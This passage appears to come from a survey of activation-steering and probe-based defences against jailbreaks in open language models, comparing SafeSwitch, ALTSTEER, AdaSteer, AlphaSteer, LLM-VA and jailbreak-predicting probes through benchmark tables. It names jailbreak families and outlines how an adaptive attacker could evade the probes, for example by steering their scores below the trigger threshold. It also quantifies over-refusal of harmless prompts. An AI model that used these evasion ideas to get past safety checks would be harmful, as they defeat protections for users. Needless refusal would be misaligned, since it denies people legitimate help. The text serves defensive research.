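| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% / 73.5 | 49.4% / 63.5 | 2.3% / 36.5 | 6.6% / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% / 70.5 | 52.7% / 58.5 | 2.8% / 40.5 | 11.1% / 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% / 74.0 | 40.4% / 35.0 | 2.0% / 30.0 | 9.0% / 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% / 79.0 | 12.4% / 11.0 | 0.8% / 2.0 | 7.6% / 55.5 |

On Llama, the always-on head cut compliance by 55.8 percentage points and SafeSwitch cut it by 51.6, or 92% as much. The always-on head lowered the XSTest score by 37 points and SafeSwitch lowered it by 11, or 30% as much. On the other three models, SafeSwitch achieved 88% to 92% of the always-on head's reduction in compliance. Its drop on XSTest was about 30% as large as the always-on head's on Qwen and Ministral and 45% as large on Yi.

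SafeSwitch reduced performance on ordinary tasks less than the always-on head did. On Alpaca-Eval, it lowered Llama's win rate against GPT-4 from 32.6% to 30.6% and the other models' win rates by 1.6 to 5.5 points, while the always-on head lowered win rates by 12 to 34 points. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, SafeSwitch left accuracy unchanged on three models and lowered it by 0.05 points on Llama.

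SafeSwitch still loses a substantial 9 to 23.5 points on XSTest. On Llama, the loss is about the same as with the safety prompt, but SafeSwitch provides far more protection.

A result on a larger model, Yi-1.5-34B, suggests that the pattern is not specific to these four models. SafeSwitch cut the model's SORRY-Bench compliance from 67.3% to 7.7% and lowered its XSTest score by 14 points, compared with 20 points for the 9-billion-parameter version. Han and colleagues also trained Llama with Circuit Breaker, a method that alters a model's weights so that its activations change when it starts to produce something harmful. With the same training data, Circuit Breaker left compliance at 25.0%, although it did slightly better than SafeSwitch on Alpaca-Eval.

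### What the 80% includes

The second safety benchmark was the set of harmful requests from TrustLLM, a broad test of trustworthiness. SafeSwitch lowered compliance on these requests from 19.2% to 7.6% on Llama, and from 28–37% to 9–13% on the other models. It removed 85–91% of the compliant answers on SORRY-Bench but only 61–74% on TrustLLM. The average reduction over all eight combinations of model and benchmark is about 78%, so "approximately 80%" is fair.

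The 58% starting point on SORRY-Bench deserves some caution, because Lee and colleagues found that the same Llama model refused 76% of the benchmark's plain requests. Reworded requests and a stricter way of counting refusals could explain most of the gap. The benchmark's 45 categories also include medical, legal and financial advice and the promotion of a religion, which many people would want a model to help with. On four other sets of harmful requests, Llama complied with only 4% to 13% before SafeSwitch and 0% to 4% after it. On one of them, HarmBench, the safety prompt alone reduced compliance to 0.5%, slightly lower than SafeSwitch's 1%.

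### Training on the benchmarks used for scoring

Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on refusals to SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM instructions, and the main scores come from the same two benchmarks. To see how well the head transfers, they also trained versions on only one of the two. The table gives compliance with no refusal head, with a head trained only on the *other* benchmark, and with a head trained on both.

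| Model | SORRY-Bench: none → other → both | TrustLLM: none → other → both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 29.6% → 6.6% | 19.2% → 8.9% → 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 52.1% → 11.1% | 28.1% → 26.1% → 9.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 39.6% → 9.0% | 36.8% → 34.3% → 9.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 22.0% → 7.6% | 37.1% → 20.6% → 12.6% |

Han and colleagues conclude that SafeSwitch generalises well. Their TrustLLM result makes this a reasonable conclusion for Llama, the model they feature in the main text. It is hard to accept for Qwen and Yi, where a head trained on SORRY-Bench reduced compliance on TrustLLM by only two or three percentage points.

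Unfamiliar requests may be only part of the explanation. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen's head on TrustLLM alone and tested it on TrustLLM, compliance was still 25.7%. The head did badly even on the topics it was trained on, so it probably had too little training, and combining the benchmarks may have helped partly by supplying more examples. If so, a developer with a larger and more varied set of refusals might get most of the main reported reduction in compliance on new requests too, but the experiment does not establish this.

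The transfer test also covers only half of the system, because Han and colleagues varied the data for the refusal head but trained the probes on SORRY-Bench in every run. The probes' errors suggest that they work best on data similar to their training data. Averaged over the four models, they wrongly predicted a harmful answer in 2.6% of cases on SORRY-Bench and 12.2% on TrustLLM.

### Jailbreaks

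No version of the paper tests SafeSwitch against an attack that searches for a working prompt, such as GCG or PAIR, or against an adaptive attack. Han and colleagues' "20 jail-breaking techniques" are SORRY-Bench's rewordings, such as role play, appeals to authority and technical language. These rewordings are a static attack set, and the probes were trained on prompts from the same collection. The scores pool all the techniques, so a weakness against one would not show. Han and colleagues also took prompts from HarmBench, a standard set for testing attacks, but these seem to have been its plain requests, since unprotected Llama complied with only 6% of them.

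An attacker who knows that SafeSwitch multiplies the two probes' scores could keep the product below 0.5 by making the request look harmless to the first probe, a weakness CAST shares, or by making the second probe predict a refusal. If the system decides after three tokens, a prompt that gets the model to open with an apology and then answer might be enough. Qwen produced an answer of that kind under CAST. Repeating the compliance check throughout the answer could counter this attack, but it risks more false alarms. Nobody has published a test of either the attack or the countermeasure on SafeSwitch.

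### What the probes get wrong

The probes were least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and religious promotion. Han and colleagues suggest that these topics are rare in the models' training text. More generally, accuracy was lower in categories where the model complied more often.

Han and colleagues give two examples of requests the probe missed. One asks, in heavy slang, for a sign promoting Shinto. SORRY-Bench classifies this as harmful because it promotes a religion, but few people would mind if a probe let it through. The other, more worrying request asks the model to explain quantum computers, reverse a linked list (a simple programming exercise) and write a malicious remark about someone's parenting, all in one prompt. The harmless tasks seem to have hidden the harmful one. The probe takes its input from a single token's activation, and they suspect that it misses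 information from earlier in the prompt.

The false alarms include questions about how Black people suffered discrimination under Jim Crow, how to bomb the enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3 and how to kill a mosquito. All three use alarming words in a harmless context, and training on the poison-and-dessert pairs does little to help a probe recognize that. A fourth false alarm was a request for a toxic remark in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking symbols. The first probe was right about this request, but the second predicted that the model would comply when it actually refused. This kind of mistake does little damage because it only replaces one refusal with another.

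The false alarm rate was 21.4% on XSTest, 9.7% on Alpaca-Eval and 1.1% on TriviaQA. The Alpaca-Eval figure is the most troubling for a public service because those instructions look like everyday use. At that rate, the system would switch on the refusal head for nearly one in ten harmless requests.

Not all of those users would get a refusal, because the head itself is somewhat selective. When it ran on every question, Llama's TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 66.9%, so the model must have answered nearly all of them. But this varies a lot between models, and Ministral's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 25.1% in the same test. A developer could raise the threshold above 0.5 to reduce false alarms, but Han and colleagues report no results for other values.

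### Refusals that give a reason

Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on explained refusals because a bare "I can't help with that" doesn't tell users why the model refused. They used GPT-4 to classify refusals as "hard" (unexplained) or "soft" (explained). SafeSwitch raised the share of refusals that were soft from 33% to 70% on Llama and from 33% to 80% on Yi. Qwen and Ministral already explained about 95% of their refusals, and with SafeSwitch they explained at least 99%.

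With SafeSwitch, Llama explains only 70% of its refusals because SafeSwitch mostly leaves the model's own refusals unchanged. Without it, Llama refused 41.9 of every 100 SORRY-Bench requests and explained 33.4% of those refusals, or 14.0. SafeSwitch added 51.6 refusals. If all the new refusals came with a reason and the old ones stayed the same, the share would be (14.0 + 51.6) / 93.4, or 70%. The same calculation for Yi gives 79%. This assumes that the reported figures come from SORRY-Bench, which the close match makes likely. The match also suggests that the compliance probe works as intended, keeping SafeSwitch off when the model is already going to refuse.

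Han and colleagues define a soft refusal as one that offers both a reason and constructive suggestions. But their instructions to GPT-4 mention only the reason, so the figures don't show whether users got a useful alternative.

### ALTSTEER: refusing and then offering an alternative

Kwon, Lim and colleagues at Chung-Ang University in Seoul took up that problem in *ALTSTEER* (August 2026). Their method starts an answer as a refusal, then steers it towards an explanation and a safe alternative. It needs no fine-tuning. Like CAST, it adds vectors to the activations, but it uses two.

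The refusal vector is the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answers. Because both sets of prompts are harmful, the difference should reflect the decision to refuse more than the topic. To compute the alternative vector, Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same harmful requests under two sets of instructions and took the difference between the mean activations. One set asked for a one-sentence refusal followed by a reason and a safe alternative, and the other asked for only a one-sentence refusal. They then subtracted the alternative vector's component along the refusal vector, so that adjusting one has less effect on the other.

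The strengths of the two vectors change as the answer gets longer. At token i of an answer with a maximum length of T tokens:

refusal strength = (initial refusal strength) × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = (initial alternative strength) × (1 + √(i/T))

A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the refusal vector has fallen to half its initial strength and the alternative vector has risen to 1.5 times its own. At the maximum length, the refusal vector reaches zero and the alternative vector reaches double its initial strength. Most answers stop well before then. If the limit is 500 tokens and an answer ends after 80, the refusal vector is still at 60% of its initial strength at the last token.

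A "safe" alternative may still contain some of what the user asked for. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure leakage, the share of alternatives that are unsafe, and count only the rest as successes. They report more constructive safe answers on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with little loss on harmless tasks, and the clearest gains on models that otherwise give short refusals.

### Comparing gates on unfamiliar prompts

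ALTSTEER's gate computes the cosine similarity between the last prompt token's activation and the refusal vector at every layer, and triggers steering if the average is above zero. In a model with three layers, similarities of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04 average 0.04, which triggers steering. Averaging makes the gate less dependent on any one layer, and fixing the cutoff at zero avoids having to tune a threshold.

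Kwon and colleagues compared this gate on Llama-3.1-8B with CAST's gate and with Latent Guard's, which checks whether a prompt is closer to typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. They built their own gate and Latent Guard's from MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, and ordinary Alpaca instructions. For CAST, they ran the grid search its developers recommend, which selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. They then tested all three gates on two sets of mathematics problems and on the harmful requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

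CAST's gate flagged many of the mathematics problems, as Sheng and colleagues had also found. Poor settings are now a less likely explanation, because CAST's own search chose them. Latent Guard had the opposite problem and missed many of the harmful requests. ALTSTEER's gate separated the two kinds of prompt most consistently. The comparison is limited because ALTSTEER's developers ran it, it covers one model, and it leaves out SafeSwitch.

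The result also does not mean that ALTSTEER's gate is the best choice against jailbreaks, because the gate measures nearly the opposite of what SafeSwitch's second probe measures. SafeSwitch intervenes when it predicts that the model will comply with a harmful request, whereas ALTSTEER intervenes when the model's activations already lean towards refusal. ALTSTEER's approach makes sense for improving refusals the model would give anyway, and it explains why mathematics problems, which give the model no reason to refuse, cause so little trouble. But a successful jailbreak is a harmful request that the model is not inclined to refuse, so its score could easily fall below zero, and ALTSTEER would then leave the harmful answer unchanged.

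## AdaSteer and AlphaSteer: refusal steering whose strength depends on the prompt

CAST and SafeSwitch apply the same intervention to every prompt they flag, but *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks differ in how much steering they need. Some kinds put the model's activations much further from refusal than others, and the greater the distance, the stronger the steering must be to make the model refuse. A fixed strength is therefore too weak for some attacks, and raising it makes every false alarm more damaging.

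AdaSteer (April 2025) and AlphaSteer (June 2025, revised in February 2026) calculate a steering strength from each prompt's activation. Harmful prompts should get a strong push towards refusal and harmless ones little or none. Neither method changes the model's weights.

### How AdaSteer sets its strength

AdaSteer uses two directions, both computed from activations at the last token of the prompt:

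d_R = (mean on harmful prompts the model refuses) − (mean on harmful prompts it answers)

d_H = (mean on harmless prompts the model answers) − (mean on harmful prompts it answers)

Zhao and colleagues call d_R the rejection direction and d_H the harmfulness direction, although d_H actually points towards harmless prompts. For a new prompt with activation h, AdaSteer measures a position along each direction, starting from m, the mean on harmful prompts the model answers:

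p_R = (h − m) · d_R and p_H = (h − m) · d_H

A low p_R means that the model is far from refusing, and a high p_H means that the prompt looks harmless. Two linear formulas turn these positions into a refusal strength and a compliance strength:

λ_r = w_r p_R + b_r and λ_c = w_c p_H + b_c

After applying upper and lower limits to both strengths, the system steers at every layer and token:

h′ = h + λ_r d_R + λ_c v

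Here v is a vector meant to cancel the push towards refusal on harmless prompts. Its formula is v = (d_R · d_H) d_R, so it too lies along the rejection direction. As written, AdaSteer moves activations only along d_R, and d_H only helps determine how far.

To fit the refusal strength, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered, increased the steering until it refused, and fitted a line to each prompt's position and the strength needed. For the compliance strength, they took OR-Bench prompts that the model wrongly refused under refusal steering and recorded how much compliance steering it took to restore the answer. They then adjusted both lines by grid search on more OR-Bench prompts and four popular role-play jailbreaks. The fit needs only 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, with equal numbers of refused harmful prompts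 and answered harmless ones.

The Llama settings show how this works in practice. The formula is λ_r = −0.02 p_R − 1.2, with limits of 0.08 and 0.22:

- Prompts using the AIM jailbreak have an average p_R of −71.8, which gives 0.24. The upper limit reduces this to 0.22.
- ReNeLLM prompts average −65.1, which gives 0.10.
- Ordinary AlpacaEval instructions average −51.0, which gives −0.18. The lower limit raises this to 0.08.

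Every prompt therefore gets a push towards refusal of at least 0.08, more than a third of the maximum, and the compliance strength has to cancel it on harmless prompts. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance strength, Llama's compliance with harmless but alarming-sounding prompts fell from 97.8% to 74.4%, while its resistance to jailbreaks barely changed.

For each direction, Zhao and colleagues call the link between a prompt's position and the steering strength it needs a "law". The harmfulness law does not hold well on Qwen, where jailbreaks average about 48 on the p_H scale and harmless prompts about 40, the reverse of what the law predicts. The fitted slope w_c is negative on Qwen, so the prompts that look most harmless get the least compliance steering. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that d_H separates the two groups poorly on Qwen and credit AdaSteer's good results to tuning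 on validation prompts.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer learns a matrix Δ for each layer it steers and changes the activation as follows:

h′ = h + λΔh

The overall strength λ is the same for every prompt, but Δh varies. Ideally, Δh is zero for a harmless prompt and equals the refusal vector r for a harmful one. Sheng and colleagues compute r the same way AdaSteer computes d_R.

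The columns of the matrix H are the activations of harmless prompts. The condition ΔH = 0 means that every row of Δ is perpendicular to all of these activations. The vectors perpendicular to all of them form the null space of H (strictly, its left null space).

H has about 14,000 columns, so it is easier to work with the smaller matrix HHᵀ, which has the same null space. If HHᵀx = 0, then xᵀHHᵀx = |Hᵀx|² = 0, so x is perpendicular to every column of H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Since PH = 0, steering with Δ = MP leaves the harmless activations unchanged for any matrix M.

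An exact null space probably doesn't exist, because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and those from 14,000 varied prompts are likely to span all of them. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. Harmless activations have only small components along the corresponding eigenvectors, so steering changes them only slightly.

For harmful prompts, AlphaSteer chooses M to minimise

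‖MPH_m − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

where H_m holds the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts and every column of R is r. The second term penalises large matrices to limit overfitting. This problem has a direct solution, and computing it for Llama took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

A two-dimensional example shows the result. Suppose all the harmless activations lie on the diagonal, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), a typical harmful one is (3, 1), and r = (2, 0). P maps (2, 2) to (0, 0) and (3, 1) to (1, −1). With λ = 1 and no penalty, the matrix that meets both requirements is

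Δ(x, y) = (x − y, 0)

The prompt at (2, 2) gets no change, while the one at (3, 1) gets the full push of (2, 0) and moves to (5, 1). A borderline prompt at (2.1, 2) gets a push of only (0.1, 0). But a harmless prompt at (2, 1) gets (1, 0), half the full push, because the method had no similar harmless prompts in its training data from which to learn to leave it unchanged.

The solution is also simpler than it looks. Every column of R is the same vector, so r factors out of the formula for M, and the steering term becomes

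Δh = (w · h) r

for some vector w. In the example, w = (0.5, −0.5). This makes w a linear probe that gives harmful prompts a score near 1 and harmless ones a score near 0, and AlphaSteer uses the score directly as the steering strength instead of comparing it with a threshold. AdaSteer also moves activations along a refusal direction by an amount that depends on linear scores. It takes its two scores from one layer each and limits them, while AlphaSteer computes a new score at every layer it steers.

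### Attack success by jailbreak type

Both papers build their attacks from 100 AdvBench requests and use GPT-4o to judge whether the model refused. The table gives attack success without and with each method. The multilingual attack translates requests into languages with little training data.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: AdaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B: AlphaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B: AdaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B: AlphaSteer | Gemma-2-9B: AdaSteer | Gemma-2-9B: AlphaSteer |
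|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 43% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 75% → 0% | 94% → 9% | 100% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% → 0% | 52% → 1% | 53% → 2% | 98% → 0% | 69% → 5% | 95% → 2% |
| Cipher | 100% → 18% | 100% → 37% | 100% → 12% | 99% → 0% | 100% → 25% | 100% → 0% |
| GCG | 40% → 10% | 42% → 3% | 12% → 8% | 78% → 0% | 10% → 14% | 25% → 0% |
| Jailbroken | 39% → 15% | 25% → 8% | 54% → 22% | 29% → 5% | 43% → 14% | 32% → 1% |
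| Multilingual | 33% → 0% | – | 86% → 10% | – | 99% → 14% | – |
| PAIR | – | 55% → 2% | – | 81% → 12% | – | 83% → 9% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% → 14% | 72% → 0% | 97% → 4% | 96% → 2% | 73% → 18% | 92% → 1% |
| Average | 55% → 8% | 51% → 7% | 59% → 8% | 79% → 3% | 70% → 14% | 75% → 2% |

These are large reductions, but they don't show which method is better. The AIM jailbreak succeeded against unprotected Qwen 8% of the time in one paper and 75% in the other, so the two sets of attacks differ in difficulty. Three researchers worked on both papers, but neither paper tests the other's method.

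The comparisons with older methods have a similar problem. On Llama, average attack success was 23% in both papers with Jailbreak Antidote, which steers every prompt but changes only selected parts of the activation. With CAST, Zhao and colleagues got 37%, while Sheng and colleagues got 17%. The gap is wider on Gemma, where average attack success with CAST was 66% in one paper and 27% in the other. On AIM alone, it was 92% and 9%. Since CAST is so sensitive to its settings, either paper's margin over CAST is weak evidence that its own method is better.

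The choice of judge also affects how much protection AlphaSteer seems to add. When Sheng and colleagues scored the same Llama responses with Llama Guard 3, average attack success was 29% without AlphaSteer and 1% with it. Much of the difference between the judges comes from the Cipher attack, where GPT-4o labeled all 100 unprotected responses as jailbreaks and Llama Guard labeled none. Sheng and colleagues prefer GPT-4o's labels because the model did not refuse. But in their example of such a disagreement, the model answers an encoded request with general advice about encryption and strong passwords, which would not help an attacker. AlphaSteer does well under both judges, but part of its reported benefit on encoded prompts probably comes from replacing useless answers with refusals.

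### Over-refusal and general ability

Both methods had little effect on harmless prompts in their developers' own tests. Zhao and colleagues averaged compliance over XSTest and OKTest, which is a set of 300 safe questions containing alarming words. Sheng and colleagues used only XSTest. On AlpacaEval, a score of 50% again means no change from the original model.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
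|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer: compliance, XSTest and OKTest | 94.4% → 97.9% | 95.0% → 91.1% | 86.3% → 92.8% |
| AdaSteer: AlpacaEval | 50.0% | 48.4% | 48.3% |
| AlphaSteer: compliance, XSTest | 92.4% → 91.2% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 82.0% → 79.2% |
| AlphaSteer: AlpacaEval | 48.1% | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| AlphaSteer: MATH | 45% → 46% | 67% → 65% | 44% → 43% |
| AlphaSteer: GSM8K | 81% → 84% | 96% → 95% | 79% → 79% |

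For comparison, adding AlphaSteer's refusal vector to every prompt reduced Llama's XSTest compliance to 4%. AdaSteer reduced over-refusal on Llama and Gemma, which is possible because its steering towards compliance can outweigh its steering towards refusal.

AlphaSteer avoided the collapse in mathematics performance that Sheng and colleagues had found with CAST. AlphaSteer's harmless training set included 900 mathematics problems, but removing them made little difference. Without them, Llama still solved 48% of the MATH problems and 84% of the GSM8K problems. Zhao and colleagues did not test AdaSteer on mathematics.

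The amount of harmless training data matters far more. When Sheng and colleagues cut it from 14,000 prompts to 3,000, Llama's XSTest compliance fell from 91% to 58%. The constraint protects only activations that resemble the harmless training data, so a smaller set leaves more kinds of harmless prompts unprotected, like the unfamiliar prompt at (2, 1) in the example.

The share of eigenvalues treated as zero has a similar effect. Raising it from 60% to 99% cut average attack success on Llama from about 7% to 1%, but also lowered XSTest compliance to 78% and halved the MATH score to 23%. So the null-space constraint doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and usefulness, although it seems to balance the two better than always-on steering does.

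### How hard the attack tests were

AdaSteer was tested only against static attacks. AlphaSteer's main tests were also static, but Sheng and colleagues also ran an adaptive GCG attack with full access to the defended Llama model. After 200 optimisation steps, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time against the unprotected model, 20.5% against always-on steering and 4.5% against AlphaSteer. The static GCG prompts had never succeeded against always-on steering, so the static test had greatly overstated that defence's strength.

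AlphaSteer's result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack on one model. An attacker who knows how AlphaSteer works could optimise GCG's string to also keep w · h near zero, which would turn the steering off. Sheng and colleagues did not report testing this.

The protection can also depend sharply on λ. FlipAttack hides a request by reversing its characters or words. Two versions of this attack succeeded against Llama 98% and 100% of the time at λ = 0.4, but only 1% and 16% of the time at the chosen setting of 0.5. Developers therefore still have to choose the overall strength carefully, even when the method adjusts it to each prompt.

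Neither group tested a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-VA* that such models are difficult for steering methods in general because developers would have to calculate the steering vectors after the model has written its reasoning, which takes a lot of compute, and because the reasoning varies randomly between runs.

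### AlphaSteer in an outside test

Zhang and colleagues, based mostly at Zhejiang University, used AlphaSteer as a baseline when they tested their own method, LLM-VA, on 12 open models. They did not test AdaSteer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets they did not use for training, with the safety classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge.

| Test | No steering | AlphaSteer | LLM-VA |
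|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: harmful requests answered | 0.58% | 0.19% | 7.69% |
| OR-Bench toxic subset: harmful requests answered | 3.05% | 1.37% | 5.80% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts: answered | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| OR-Bench: harmless prompts refused | 48.2% | 61.9% | 46.9% |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 16.6% | 27.1% | 6.6% |

On AdvBench's 520 requests, AlphaSteer reduces harmful answers from three to one. The percentages imply 13 fewer harmful answers across all three sets of harmful requests and 199 more refusals across the two sets of harmless ones, or about 15 more refusals for every harmful answer prevented.

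Llama already refused all but 23 of about 1,350 of these harmful requests, so even a perfect defence could have prevented only 23 harmful answers. But it answered 834 of the 1,500 harmless prompts, and steering could turn any of those answers into a refusal. Borderline prompts are especially at risk because the probe is likely to score them higher and the model may need only a little steering to refuse them.

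All the harmful requests in this comparison were plain ones, not jailbreaks, so it captures the refusals AlphaSteer adds but misses most of its benefit. Sheng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer reduced average jailbreak success on Llama by 43 percentage points, while Zhang and colleagues found that it raised refusals on OR-Bench by 14 points. If we take both figures at face value, a service that receives three borderline prompts for every jailbreak attempt would see about one added refusal for each jailbreak stopped. If one harmful answer is as bad as 100 unnecessary refusals, AlphaSteer breaks even at about 300 borderline prompts per jailbreak attempt. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how often people attack the service and how much damage a successful attack would do.

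The settings might explain some of the over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers, and Sheng and colleagues had published settings for this Llama model. But Sheng and colleagues saw XSTest compliance fall by only 1.2 points, while refusals rose by 10.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' test. The amount of harmless training data may be one reason for the difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used to fit AlphaSteer, and their training split contains only about 800 harmless ones. If they used those, a large increase in over-refusal would be expected from the results of the test with 3,000 prompts. The different judge may also have contributed, and each result comes from a single run.

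The results on other models are mixed. AlphaSteer increased refusals on OR-Bench for eight of the 12 models and reduced them for four. On Qwen3-4B, it cut them from 44% to 22%, but the share of AdvBench requests the model answered rose from 1% to 34%. Steering towards refusal should not make a model answer more requests, so the settings were probably wrong for this model. Zhang and colleagues had copied settings from similar models where no published ones existed. *PatchBench* (2026), a later outside test of over-refusal near known failures, instead refitted both AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on its own training data.

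### What LLM-VA does instead

LLM-VA permanently changes the model's weights, so it needs no probe or steering while the model runs. At each layer, Zhang and colleagues train two linear classifiers. One gives a direction v_a that separates prompts the model answers from those it refuses, and the other a direction v_b that separates harmless prompts from harmful ones. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in all 12 models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's decision to answer is largely independent of its assessment of safety, and that this independence causes both jailbreaks and over-refusal.

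They therefore try to make the decision to answer follow the safety assessment. For a layer with input x and weight matrix W, they look for a change D such that

x(W + D)v_a = (σ_a / σ_b) xWv_b for every x

The ratio σ_a / σ_b adjusts for how widely the layer's outputs vary along the two directions. The smallest change that satisfies the equation is

D = ((σ_a / σ_b) Wv_b − Wv_a) v_aᵀ

For example, if σ_a is half of σ_b, an output of +3 along v_b produces +1.5 along v_a and encourages an answer, while −3 produces −1.5 and encourages a refusal. Changing one layer alters the inputs to later ones, so Zhang and colleagues recompute the directions and repeat the process up to 30 times. They keep the version with the best F1 on validation data.

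LLM-VA's average F1 on its main test sets was 11.45% higher than AlphaSteer's, counting answers to harmless prompts as true positives. It also kept about 96% of the original models' performance on general tasks. However, each of these test sets has only 50 prompts, and the results on unfamiliar data are weaker. On Llama, LLM-VA prevented 36 unnecessary refusals but added 62 harmful answers. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of AdvBench requests answered from 54% to 27%, but refusals on OR-Bench rose from 7% to 37%.

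Zhang and colleagues also warn that linking the two decisions could create a new weakness. If an attacker can make a harmful request look safe in the model's activations, the modified weights will make the model more likely to answer it. They did not test LLM-VA against an adaptive attack of this kind.

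## Changing activations with a probe that predicts jailbreak success

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer score each prompt to decide how far to push its activations along a refusal direction. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the direction of the push from the probe. The probe predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed, and the researchers change the model's activations so that it predicts failure. They posted the paper in November 2024 and published it a year later at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work internally. They present the method mainly as a way to study jailbreaks and secondarily as a defence, which explains some of the gaps in their tests.

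### Predicting whether an attack will work

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to each of 300 harmful requests. The methods include role play, leetspeak, encodings such as Base64, fake earlier dialogues and instructions to begin with a harmless-sounding opening. With the unmodified requests included, this gave 10,800 attempts (300 × 36), which they ran on five open models. The HarmBench classifier, a judge model, labeled each attempt as a success or a failure.

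The probes in earlier sections mostly learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Here every request is harmful, so an alarming topic doesn't help predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Success also depends on the model, since a prompt that works on Ministral may fail on Llama.

Kirch and colleagues averaged the last prompt token's activations over all layers and trained three kinds of probe on the result: logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small two-layer transformer. They used equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

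| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Linear probe accuracy | Small network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.6% | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Ministral-8B | 35.9% | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 81% | 81% | 79% |

The linear probe does about as well as the others. The test sets had between 197 and 1,138 prompts, so differences of two or three points mean little.

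Most attacks fail, so the balanced test overstates how often a flagged attempt would succeed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe caught 90% of the successful attempts and wrongly flagged 17% of the failed ones. Out of 1,000 attempts in the original mix, it would flag about 72 of the 80 successes and 153 of the 920 failures, so only about a third of the flagged attempts would have worked. The false alarms do little harm if the response is a refusal, since the model was not going to help with those attempts anyway.

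### Lowering the predicted chance of success

With the linear probe, the defence subtracts a multiple of the probe's weights from the activation of every token in the prompt and the answer, at the model's middle layer:

h′ = h − αw

Subtracting αw from the activations lowers the probe's score before the sigmoid by α|w|². If |w|² is 25 and α is 0.2, the score falls by 5, which lowers a predicted chance of jailbreak success from 50% to 0.7%. This is always-on steering with −w in place of the usual refusal vector.

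With the small network, the direction can differ from one activation to the next. If p is the network's score before the sigmoid, then

p = Σ aⱼ ReLU(uⱼ · h + cⱼ) + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Hidden units that output zero have no influence on small changes to h, so the gradient, the direction in which p rises fastest, is the sum of aⱼuⱼ over the remaining units. The defence chooses a lower target for p and takes several steps against the gradient of the squared error:

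h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h, where L = (p − target)² and target = min(−t, p − t)

Here η is the step size and t is a positive number between 5 and 40. (The paper writes the target as min(t, p − t) with a negative t. That would raise some scores that are already very low, so it is probably a slip.)

Suppose the network has two hidden units and p = 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1. At (1, −1), only the first unit is active and p = 1. With t = 5, the target is −5, and one step with η = 0.05 moves the activation to (−0.2, −1), where p = −1. At (−1, 3), only the second unit is active, and the same step moves the activation to (−1, 2.3). The first step changes only x and the second changes only y, whereas a linear probe would move both points in the same direction.

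Neither version has a gate. A developer could add one, but Kirch and colleagues trained the probes only on harmful requests, so nobody knows how the probes would score harmless ones, such as a request for a recipe or a mathematics problem.

The method also uses the probe differently from how it was trained. Training used one token per prompt, averaged over layers, while the defence applies the probe to every token at a single layer. Probes do not transfer well between layers: small networks trained on one layer and tested on another averaged only 57% to 68% accuracy, depending on the model. It is therefore somewhat surprising that the intervention works, and its success may not depend on the probe predicting accurately at each token.

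### Effects on compliance and general ability

Kirch and colleagues tested the defence on 100 plain harmful requests, so the results do not directly measure jailbreak success. They compared the defence with a simple form of safety fine-tuning, a single pass over the probes' training data. The table shows the share of requests that the model fulfilled, according to the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | No defence | Linear probe | Transformer probe | Small-network probe | Fine-tuning |
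|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 21% | 13% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 11% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14% | 13% | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| Ministral-8B | 45% | 25% | 16% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 14% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Average | 21.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 11.8% |

The small network has by far the best average, but Gemma and Ministral account for 80% of its total reduction in jailbreak success. On Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, it stopped only two requests in a hundred, which could be chance. Fine-tuning did better on Llama.

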